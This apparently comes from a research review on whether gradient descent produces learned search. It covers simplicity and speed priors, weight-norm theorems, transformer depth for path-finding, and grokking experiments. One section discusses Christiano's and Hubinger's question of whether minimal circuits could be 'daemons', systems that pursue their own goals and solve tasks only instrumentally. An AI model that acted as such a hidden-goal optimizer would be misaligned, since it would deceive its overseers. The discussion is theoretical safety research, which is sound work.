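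Gradient descent follows one path through the weights and may never come near the best region, so it isn't a Bayesian learner. But in small networks the difference may not matter much. Mingard and colleagues combined the random-weight probabilities with the fit to the data to predict how often training would end at each level of complexity, and their predictions matched the main trends. They expect the training procedure to introduce further biases, which they think probably explain much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4, so applying the result from a seven-digit task to a language model is risky.

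### Shortcuts when data are few

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) used the two-part code to predict what networks would learn from a given amount of data. In one test, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, using a version of Colored MNIST, which adds colour to images of digits. The digit's shape was a reliable clue but harder to learn than its colour, which was unreliable. For each clue, the two-part code has a fixed length for the model and a length for the errors that grows with the number of images, as in the maze example.

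To estimate the fixed cost, Marty and colleagues made datasets in which only one clue was informative and trained networks on larger and larger portions of them. At each stage they measured how badly the network predicted examples it hadn't yet seen. The description length is the total extra loss before the network has finished learning:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\big],$$

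where $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before number $i$, and $p_N$ is the final one.

The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and switched to the shape of the digit at about the dataset size that the code predicted. The switch was gradual, probably because a network can use some of both clues. When colour was less reliable, the switch came at a smaller dataset size, also as predicted.

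In another set of tests, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the answer even better than the digit did, but only for a network that had memorised a bank of arbitrary patterns. The networks used the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. With a larger bank of patterns, they needed more data before they switched. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data can therefore move a network away from a general method and towards memorised answers, as it did here because the memorised patterns predicted the training data better.

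The match is impressive, but the description lengths came from how fast networks learn. Marty and colleagues showed that how fast a network learns each clue alone predicts which one it will use when it has both. A search with a very short program would still have a long description by this measure if gradient descent found it slowly. So the experiment is evidence that gradient descent favours solutions that are quick to learn, which may not have the shortest code.

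The measure also depends on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data reduces the number of additional bits that complex solutions need, so a network can adopt them after fewer examples. A network that had already learned to represent walls and positions might therefore need far fewer additional bits for a maze search than one starting from random weights.

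### Small weights and short programs

A more direct source of simplicity pressure may be weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. In 2026, Tiberiu Musat proved a link between small weights and short programs. The theorem in Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, concerns looped transformers, which run the same layer again and again. Their weights must be multiples of a fixed number $\delta$. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a network that computes $f$, then

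$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}.$$

The numerator on the left is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power $p$. With $p = 2$ it is the sum of squares, which ordinary weight decay penalises. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows without limit.

The logarithm comes from encoding the positions of the weights. Each non-zero weight is at least $\delta$ in size, so the left side is at least the number of non-zero weights, $M$. Listing the positions and values of those weights is enough to describe the network. Each position takes about $\log_2 M$ bits, which gives roughly $M \log_2 M$ bits in total. A network with few non-zero weights therefore always has a short program.

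To prove the other direction, Musat constructed a network that stores a program in the pattern of its zero and non-zero weights, reads it out bit by bit, and then simulates a general-purpose computer running it. This shows that a network with small weights can implement any short program, though gradient descent seems unlikely to find such an interpreter.

For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the storage pattern in Musat's proof uses about 375,000. The proof's choice of sizes doesn't work below about 65,000 bits, so it provides no guarantee for a 1,000-bit maze search. Neither point is an error, because the theorem is asymptotic and describes the limit of ever longer programs. But a comparison between a search and a heuristic may depend on a few hundred bits, and an asymptotic theorem can't resolve differences that small.

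Musat also notes that the theorem covers only the best possible network, not the one that training reaches. For the network with the lowest penalised loss to be an almost optimal compressor, the weight penalty has to grow with the logarithm of the total description length, but in practice people usually choose the penalty by trial and error. The link also doesn't extend simply to random weights. If we draw the weights of ever larger looped networks independently from the same distribution, either almost none of the networks have small weights or almost none ever produce an output. Mingard and colleagues' account of random networks therefore doesn't carry over directly to looped ones.

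Weight decay can't fully explain simplicity pressure. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, recount a 2017 experiment in which image classifiers generalised only slightly worse when trained without weight decay or two other methods meant to prevent overfitting. Musat points to other features of training that tend to keep weights small, including its randomness and early stopping.

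Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proved a similar result for networks without a loop. It covers residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before, and it concerns circuit size, the number of elementary logical operations in a calculation. Instead of the plain sum of squares, Jacot used a measure that weights each connection by how much it can affect the output. A simplified version is

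$$R(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \left\| \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} \right\|.$$

If $R$ is small, we can delete all but about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ of the connections and change the output by no more than about $\epsilon$, which leaves a small circuit. Jacot showed that minimising a more complicated version of $R$ gives a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit had 1,000 operations, the guarantee would allow about a million, ignoring constant factors, which is ample room for a heuristic with a long list of exceptions.

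The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent minimises this measure. Jacot hopes to find a version for which this can be proved. The circuit-size result and Musat's theorem make simplicity pressure more plausible, but neither shows how strong it is in ordinary training.

### Loops in a feedforward network

Even if training did favour simple weights, the weights that implement a search might not be simple. The 1,000-bit maze search is short because it uses a loop. The code describes one pass of the flood, which extends the marks by one cell, and repeats that pass until the marks reach the exit. An ordinary feedforward network runs each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. If the exit is 60 steps away, the network needs 60 copies of the pass, and gradient descent has to learn every copy.

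Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 bits describe the pass and the other 100 cover everything else. With the pass written out 60 times, the search takes $100 + 60 \times 900 = 54{,}100$ bits, and it beats the heuristic only when there are at least 4,492 mazes, rather than 67. The heuristic doesn't grow in this way, because comparing each branch with the direction of the exit takes only a few steps.

A description of the finished network could say "repeat this layer 60 times" and save nearly all of those bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the function is still small, but the forms of simplicity pressure that act on the weights depend on every copy, so a short search program can correspond to a complicated set of weights. Weight decay penalises the squared weights in all 60 copies. Circuit size includes every operation in every copy, and Jacot accepts that it is a poor substitute for program length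 when a program runs for much longer than its description would suggest. Separate copies should also raise $\lambda$, since each has its own weights to get right.

How serious this is depends on which weights the architecture reuses. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can learn the rule for flooding one cell and apply it to every cell, but it still needs a new layer for each pass. A fully connected network would also have to learn the rule separately for each cell, which means 900 times in a 30×30 maze. Recurrent networks and looped transformers reuse their weights from one pass to the next, so the program's length stays close to 1,000 bits. Language models can do something similar by writing out intermediate steps, because they run the same layers again for each new word.

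The description-length argument for search is therefore much stronger for networks that reuse their weights over time. A good test would compare a network of 60 different layers with one that runs a single layer 60 times. Both take 60 consecutive steps, so limits on running time would affect them equally. If the single-layer network learned to search more often, the difference would probably come from the shorter description of its search program, or from the related fact that gradient descent has to find the search step only once.

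Besides its loop, a search program needs a model of what each action leads to. In an environment more complicated than a maze, that model may take many more bits than the loop itself, and a heuristic might not need one.

### Training as program synthesis

Some researchers go further and describe training as program synthesis, a search for a simple program that explains the data. They define a program as a calculation made of simple parts that each use only a few inputs. This would explain why the same image classifier can generalise well from real labels and also memorise random ones. A fairly short program can recognise cats, but no short program can reproduce random labels, so the network has to store them.

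The strongest evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the part that detects cars combines the outputs of parts that detect wheels, windows and car bodies, and many of its detectors share the same simple edge detectors. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic first memorise the answers and later switch to a compact method based on trigonometry. Networks with different architectures also tend to develop similar internal representations, as we might expect if each task had only a few good programs.

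This account has two large gaps, which its supporters treat as open problems. First, it isn't clear what it means for a setting of the weights to be a particular program. Programs are discrete, but we can move smoothly from a network with a certain subroutine to one without it by changing the weights, and there is no obvious point at which the program changes. Second, it isn't clear how gradient descent could find short programs, since it is only a local search and known methods for searching over programs in general take exponential time.

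Even if the account is right, it doesn't favour search in particular. The car detector and the trigonometric method are compact, but they calculate an answer directly instead of comparing candidates, which makes them amortised functions in Millidge's sense. They are the clearest examples of programs inside networks, and they show that training can find short direct methods. To produce search, training would have to favour it over those methods as well as over lookup tables.

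Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise the broader appeal to simplicity. Theorems in classical learning theory show that if a whole class of models is simple, in the sense of being too limited to fit arbitrary data, good performance on enough training examples is a reliable sign of good performance on new ones. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to generalisation in the same way, and they argue that the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about which models are good.

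Musat derives a bound on a network's errors on new data from the size of its weights. The bound is useful only if some network with small weights fits the training data, which depends on the task, so it is not the counterexample it may appear to be. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about earlier bounds based on compression.

They also stress that the simplicity of an individual model depends on the language used to describe it. For learned search, this dependence matters more than the question of generalisation. The architecture and training procedure serve as the language for a neural network. A loop has a short description in a programming language but a very long one in a feedforward network, so a programmer's ability to write a path-finder in a few lines is weak evidence that one is simple for a network.

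How well a search describes the training data also depends on where the data came from. If a path-finding program generated the routes in a training set, a search can describe them exactly. People's moves in a game come from a mixture of planning, habit and mistakes. The shortest description of those moves might include a search, but it would also need to describe the habits, and a description of the habits alone might be accurate enough.

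## Speed pressure and the limits on computation per answer

A short search program can still take a long time to run. Limits on computation could therefore discourage learned search even where simplicity pressure favours it. "Speed pressure" can mean a penalty on running time, a penalty on circuit size or a fixed computing budget. People often conflate these, but they can favour different solutions to the same task.

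A penalty on running time worsens a solution's score with every extra step. Finding an entry in a table of a million mazes takes about 20 comparisons, because each comparison can halve the list, whereas a flood-fill search needs 60 passes to reach an exit 60 steps away. A strong enough penalty therefore favours the table. Among searches, it favours one that stops after the number of passes needed for the longest path in the training set, which would fail on mazes with longer paths.

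A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary logical operations called gates, and its size is the number of gates. Storing another maze takes more gates, so the table grows with the training set, while the flood stays the same size. The flood marks a cell if the cell is open and either it or one of its four neighbours already has a mark. Checking this takes five gates, so 60 passes over 900 cells take 270,000 gates, not counting those that read off the route. If each stored maze took 100 gates, the flood would be the smaller circuit for any set of more than 2,700 mazes.

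An ordinary network has neither penalty. It runs all its layers on every input, so a solution that needs 60 layers takes no more computation to run than one that needs three. A fixed computation budget rules out solutions that exceed it, but it doesn't favour solutions that use less of it.

### The speed prior

A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner starts with before seeing any data. In a speed prior, a program's probability falls with both its length and its running time. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, proposed the first one. He required that the total probability of everything that takes longer than time $t$ to compute should be inversely proportional to $t$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, defined a more direct version,

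$$S(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum covers every program $p$ that prints $x$, $|p|$ is the program's length in bits, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes. Each program contributes $2^{-\text{cost}}$, with

$$\text{cost} = |p| + \log_2 t(p,x).$$

Doubling a program's running time is therefore penalized as much as making the program one bit longer. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original prior in effect counts the length twice, so running time matters even less relative to length.

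For programs that run in a reasonable time, the speed prior is close to a pure simplicity prior, whereas a linear penalty, $|p| + ct$, can change which program is favoured. For 100 mazes, the search in the earlier example takes 1,000 bits and the heuristic with its list of exceptions takes 1,400. Suppose the heuristic solves all 100 mazes in 100,000 steps and the search takes 5.4 million (900 cells, 60 passes, 100 mazes). The speed prior adds 17 bits to the heuristic and 22 to the search, for totals of 1,417 and 1,022. The search would have to run for about $2^{417}$ steps before the two totals were equal. With a linear penalty, the heuristic is favoured once $c$ exceeds one bit per 13,250 steps.

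The speed prior does count heavily against exponentially slow searches. Demski (2018), in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, argued that under this prior a search has no advantage over storing its result. Finding a $k$-bit answer by brute force means trying up to $2^k$ candidates, which the prior penalizes by $k$ bits, the same as storing the answer. He assumed that a search faster than brute force needs built-in knowledge, and that the length of this knowledge cancels out the time it saves. He called the argument "very fake" and hoped it might inspire real mathematics.

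One commenter replied with the example of systems of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1. With 100 unknowns, brute force may take $2^{100}$ trials. Gaussian elimination takes roughly a million operations, which counts as about 20 bits, and its program stays the same length however many unknowns there are. A short program can therefore save an exponential amount of time. But elimination is a direct method, so the example doesn't favour search in the narrow sense.

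The tie between searching and storing also depends on there being only one problem. Storing the answers to $N$ unrelated problems takes $Nk$ bits. Searching for all of them takes $N \times 2^k$ steps, which adds a penalty of only $k + \log_2 N$ bits to the length of the program. For 100 problems with 20-bit answers, storage takes 2,000 bits, while search takes about 27 bits plus the length of the program. If a short program can check whether a candidate is right, the speed prior favours even brute-force search over stored answers once the tasks are varied enough.

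Gradient descent doesn't implement a speed prior. The usual training loss has no term for running time, and Filan and colleagues' method for computing their speed prior takes doubly exponential time. The prior is useful mainly for working out what a preference for fast programs would imply.

### Whether the smallest circuit can search

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a system that reasons about how to achieve its own goals and solves the problem only because doing so serves them. He suspected not, because if such a system reasons its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict. He didn't expect a simple proof, because a daemon's calculations could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure would find the part to remove.

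Christiano's argument is about reasoning that the task doesn't need, but a maze-solving circuit needs the flood to find the route. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured more broadly in 2019 that the smallest circuit for a problem could not be a learned optimizer of any kind.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit for a single task could contain a learning procedure. He was mainly interested in what the learned policy might do, but the same construction applies to whether search appears:

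1. Take a set of tasks, each with its own states, actions and rewards. Let $V_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on task $T$.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least $B$ over the set works by searching for a good policy and then running it. Call this circuit $\pi_{\text{learn}}$. Each task might be to classify an image using a set of labelled examples, for instance, so that the circuit has to train a classifier before it can answer.
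3. Combine the tasks into one large task, $T^*$. At the start, chance picks one of the original tasks with equal probability, and the state shows which one it is. Play then stays within that task and follows its rules and rewards.
4. The expected reward on the large task is the average over the original tasks:

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi).$$

5. A circuit therefore reaches $B$ on the large task exactly when it reaches an average of $B$ on the set. The smallest circuit is the same in both cases, so the smallest circuit for the single task $T^*$ also searches.

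The algebra is sound, but step 2 assumes without proof that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks searches. One commenter pointed out that the proof never uses this assumption, and that any other property of the circuit would carry over in the same way. The reverse also holds, since a single task is a set with one member. The reduction therefore shows that the question for one task is equivalent to the question for a set, and the answer depends entirely on the unproved assumption.

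Rohin Shah doubted that premise. He argued that people use machine learning on images because they can't write the direct program, which would be faster if they could find it. Pressure for speed should therefore replace a search with its correct output. If there are several possible tasks, the program could identify the current one and run a ready-made policy for it. If nothing is random, a lookup table needs only the best sequence of actions for each task, rather than a response to every possible state.

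Hubinger replied that circuit size counts width as well as depth, so a giant lookup table would certainly lose. He also thought a table would lose on speed alone if the set of tasks were large enough. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, where going downhill never leads to a false minimum. He would be surprised if anything were much faster than a procedure like gradient descent, and looking up the answer in a huge table could be slow. Shah agreed that tables fail on infinite sets of inputs, but he expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics rather than a general optimizer.

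The example is more convincing for some functions than for others. The lowest point of $ax^2 + bx + c$, with $a > 0$, is at $x = -b/2a$, so a circuit can find it without search. Convex functions in general have no such formula, and a natural method is to try points and move downhill. But proving the premise would require showing that no smaller circuit of any kind exists, and such proofs are notoriously difficult.

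The speed of the search also matters. A program that runs for $t$ steps can be converted into a circuit with at most about $t^2$ gates. If the running time grows slowly with the size of the problem, as it does for flooding a maze, the circuit stays manageable while a table of all possible inputs grows exponentially. If the search takes exponential time, its circuit may be as large as the table. A penalty on circuit size therefore rules out only inefficient searches.

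### What else a network could do with its budget

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov objected to Hubinger's premise on different grounds, arguing that search doesn't make the best use of computation on modern tasks and architectures. He added that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed and favours small weights rather than small circuits. He described training as adjusting a parallel calculation with perhaps 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. On this account, training favours the settings that give the best approximate answer within those limits.

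Human programmers usually want the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, and Vendrov thinks this habit makes search seem more natural than it is. If computation were unlimited, the shortest program would usually be an explicit search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it is useless on a long list. When computation and memory are limited, a search uses some that could have gone into a better direct policy, and Vendrov doubts that simplicity pressure in gradient descent is strong enough to make up for that. He suggested AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II very well, as a system that probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before acting.

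He made an exception for environments with few regularities, such as randomised mazes. If there are no good shortcuts, a search takes up little computation that heuristics could have used well, and simplicity pressure could then decide the outcome. So his argument depends on how much a direct policy would gain from the computation that a search would use. Suppose a heuristic uses five layers of a 60-layer network and is right at 92% of junctions, and using the other 55 layers would raise that only to 93%. If most wrong turnings are short dead ends, using those layers to look a little way down each branch would help far more. The best use of the 60 layers would then be a heuristic combined with a limited search.

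A commenter on Vendrov's post predicted a mixture of search and heuristics, in which the heuristics make the search much more efficient. Vendrov agreed that networks may already be learning something like it.

Wentworth replied that only brute-force search is so wasteful. If a network can learn the more efficient general-purpose methods he had in mind, the search needs few evaluations and uses little of the computation available per answer. That weakens the objection about computation, although some of these methods would not count as search in the narrow sense.

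### How many layers a path search needs

A flood that advances one cell per step could not reach an exit 60 steps away within Vendrov's 50 serial steps. Marking a path of length $D$ takes $D$ passes. Stepping back along the marks would take another $D$ steps, but a network can avoid this by flooding from the start and the exit at the same time. A cell lies on a shortest path exactly when its distances from the two ends add up to $D$, and the network can check all the cells at once. The whole search then takes a few more than $D$ layers.

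A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can do it in far fewer. It represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or the cells of a maze, and in each layer every token can draw information from distant tokens as well as nearby ones. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this to solve graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path joins two points in a network of points and links. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that a path of at most $2^\ell$ links joins $i$ to $j$. Then

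$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

Two points are within 64 links of each other if some midpoint is within 32 links of both. Each doubling of the distance takes two layers. Setting up the calculation and reading off the answer takes another 18, so a graph of $n$ points needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers. For example, 32 layers are enough for 128 points.

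Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer in which each layer can triple the distance covered. The graph is represented by a matrix $A$ that has a 1 wherever two points are the same or directly linked, so the non-zero entries of $A^3$ show which points are within three links of each other. Each layer's attention step multiplies three copies of the network's current record together, so the distance covered grows from 1 link to 3, 9, 27 and 81. Ye and colleagues proved that $L$ layers can handle every graph whose connected points are all within $3^L$ links of each other. They also proved that, if no weight is negative, any such network fails on some graph with two points $3^L + 1$ links apart.

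| Path length | Layers, one cell at a time | Layers, doubling (without the 18 others) | Layers, tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 27 | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| 60 | 60 | 12 | 4 |
| 900 | 900 | 20 | 7 |

The doubling method saves depth by doing much more work in parallel. It checks every midpoint for every pair of points, so it needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space. For a 30×30 maze that is 729 million tokens, and six doublings make about 4.4 billion checks, whereas the flood makes 54,000 cell updates. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points, but the working space would be about $10^{28}$ tokens. Doubling therefore has the advantage when serial steps are limited, but the plain flood does when the limit is on total computation.

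Growth by a constant factor per layer may be close to the best possible. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to a model in which many computers, each with limited memory, work in rounds. In that model, every known method for connectivity in graphs with few links needs at least on the order of $\log n$ rounds, and researchers conjecture that no method can do better.

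### Loops and written steps

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. Constant-depth circuits can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length, where each gate can check whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches a threshold. If a widely held conjecture about complexity classes is right, graph connectivity is outside TC⁰, so no fixed-depth transformer can solve it for graphs of every size.

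This limit does not affect a network with enough layers for the largest graph it will ever be given. A limit that holds for graphs in general also need not hold for mazes, which are a special kind of graph.

Looping removes this particular barrier. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one set of weights can solve connectivity for graphs of any size if the network repeats its middle layers about $\log_2 n$ times. Extra width is a poor substitute, because a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ unless its width grows faster than any power of the input's length.

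Written intermediate steps also add serial depth, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that the transformer is still limited to TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only as fast as $\log n$. Ten written binary digits, for instance, can form only 1,024 different texts, which a wide, shallow circuit can check in parallel. A loop of the same length can do more because it passes on all the network's activations, while a written step passes on a single token. Writing out a flood in full might take a token for each of the 900 cells, far more than $\log_2 900 \approx 10$.

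These results concern what some setting of the weights could compute, but training might not find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained ordinary transformers to track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Like search, this task needs more depth as the input grows. They measured the longest sequence that the best network of each size could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. At a fixed depth of six layers, doubling the width added only about seven items. Training found solutions that used the extra depth, at least in the best runs.

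If another common conjecture holds, looping $\log n$ times is not enough for some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. A search in which each step depends on the result of the previous one may likewise need a loop for each step. A network can get those extra steps through recurrence or by writing out intermediate steps as text, which is why Hubinger and colleagues listed statefulness among the conditions that favour search.

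### Mazes beyond the network's reach

Suppose a network outputs one move at a time through a maze, and before each move it marks cells outward from the exit, advancing one cell per layer. It has 40 layers for this but the exit is 60 steps away, so for the first 20 moves the marks don't reach its current cell and it has to choose in some other way. If the route has a junction every two steps and a heuristic chooses the right branch at 92% of them, the network gets through the first ten junctions without a mistake in about 43% of mazes, and the marks then guide it to the exit. The heuristic alone would get all 30 junctions right in about 8% of mazes.

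A search that is too shallow can therefore still be useful, and a network may combine it with a heuristic. But Ye and colleagues found that examples beyond a network's reach can also change what it learns from those within reach. In their analysis, the simplified transformer's weights split into two parts. One multiplies copies of the matrix and so follows real paths. The other uses a heuristic, predicting that two points are connected if both have many links.

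Early in training, both parts grow because both give the right answer for many easy pairs. Later, training on pairs with no path between them weakens the heuristic, which often predicts a connection anyway. Training on pairs joined by a path longer than $3^L$ strengthens it, because it can predict connections that are too long for the model to find by following paths. If the training data contains enough of these long paths, the model keeps the heuristic.

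Experiments support this account. Standard two-layer transformers learned random graphs of 20 points almost perfectly, but they got almost none right on graphs made of two separate ten-point chains. No path in those chains is longer than nine links, so two layers should have been enough. When Ye and colleagues removed every training graph with a shortest path longer than nine links, the same kind of network succeeded on the chains. A small share of longer paths did little harm to their simplified networks. Removing too many long paths also caused problems, since a one-layer network that could handle paths of three links failed on them after training only on paths of up to two.

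The path-following solution finds which points are connected but doesn't choose a route, so it is at most part of a search. *Transformers struggle to learn to search* (2025) reports a similar method in trained transformers, in which each layer enlarges the set of points known to be reachable. The proofs also assume a simplified network and non-negative weights, and the graphs in the experiments had at most 64 points.

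Even so, these results qualify both Vendrov's argument and the 2019 argument from task diversity. Although a simple heuristic was available, the network learned to follow paths when that method fitted within its depth and covered nearly all the training examples. Adding harder examples made the training set more varied but the general solution less likely, because the network had too few layers to solve them.

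## Experiments on memorising versus general solutions to one task

A small network sometimes memorises the training answers first and then, much later and with no new data, switches to a method that also works on examples outside the training set. Researchers call this delayed switch grokking. Training accuracy is perfect both before and after the switch, so grokking is a good way to study why training produces one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

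### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input gave no information about its size.

In their main example, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of that half right.

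With larger training sets, the two accuracies tended to rise together. As the training set shrank, the delay grew quickly. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the training set was 25–30% of the table.

The networks failed to generalise on some tables. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the entries for 100,000 steps. That formula is hardly longer than the ones they did learn, so networks can fail to learn a rule even if it has a short description.

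### The algorithm for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds their angles. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, where each step around the circle is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, the method works as follows:

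1. Convert each number to the cosine and sine of its angle. The angle for 5 is 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The angle for 4 is 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43.
2. Combine them with the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) \approx 0.97$$

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the angle for 2.

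3. Give each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the difference between its angle and this one. The correct answer scores 1.
4. Do the same at other frequencies, which multiply every angle by a whole number, and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | Score, frequency 1 | Score, frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
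| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency widens the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so extra frequencies matter much more. The network used five of the 56 available frequencies.

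Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the trigonometric method.

The researchers could then track the general method separately from the memorised answers during training. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes through the data. The trigonometric method formed over the next 8,000, while performance on new sums stayed poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and performance on new sums jumped. So the sudden change in test results came at the end of a gradual change inside the network.

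### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set out to explain why the general method wins. They use "circuit" for the internal mechanism that carries out a solution. Even when every training answer is right, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. Confidence depends on the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Larger weights can produce larger logits, but weight decay penalises them. The total loss is

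$$L(w) = L_{\text{data}}(w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\|w\|$ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits from a smaller norm. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

The delay arises because the network learns the general circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues illustrated this by simulating two ready-made circuits. The general circuit never took over when they made it less efficient, and it took over without delay when they let both grow equally fast.

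Which solution is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Each new example is one more thing to memorise, but a general rule already covers it. Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, memorising takes 2 units of squared norm per example and the general circuit takes 3,000 in total. Both then need the same squared norm at 1,500 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. This resembles the earlier crossover between a table of maze routes and a search program, with squared weights in place of bits. Changing $\alpha$ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it shouldn't move the crossover.

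To measure how efficiently networks memorise, Varma and colleagues trained them on random answers, which no rule can predict. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method needed the same norm at every dataset size. Results varied a lot between random starts, though, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the general circuits.

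The theory also predicted that grokking could be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on only some of them. When the number of sums kept was below a threshold, accuracy on the removed sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the networks still got every remaining training sum right. Removing examples was enough to bring memorisation back. The threshold was almost the same at every strength of weight decay, as predicted. The researchers call this reversal "ungrokking", and they also found it on other arithmetic tables.

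Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. At least six of 200 runs near that size did end with partial generalisation, including one with 83% accuracy on new sums.

The critical size depends on how the network is trained as well as on the task. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach roughly 70% accuracy on new sums, whereas networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, networks that had already grokked also ended with a lower training loss than ones that started from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical size is an "oversimplified" concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

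### Norm minimisation among solutions that fit

More recent theory describes how a network moves from one solution to another while continuing to fit the data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example with two weights. The model computes $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit it perfectly. Starting from $(-1, 1)$, gradient descent quickly reaches about $(0, 2)$, which fits the example but gets most other sums wrong. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of perfect solutions to about $(1, 1)$, where the squared norm is 2 instead of 4 and the model can add any two numbers.

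Musat proved that larger networks behave similarly when the learning rate and weight decay are extremely small. Once a network fits the data, it stays close to the set of perfect solutions and moves along it in the direction that shrinks the norm fastest. He then simulated this movement for a two-layer network learning addition modulo 37, using an approximation that kept the training error at exactly zero. For the first 500 steps the network did no better than guessing on new sums, but by about 2,000 steps it got all of them right and had arranged the numbers in circles.

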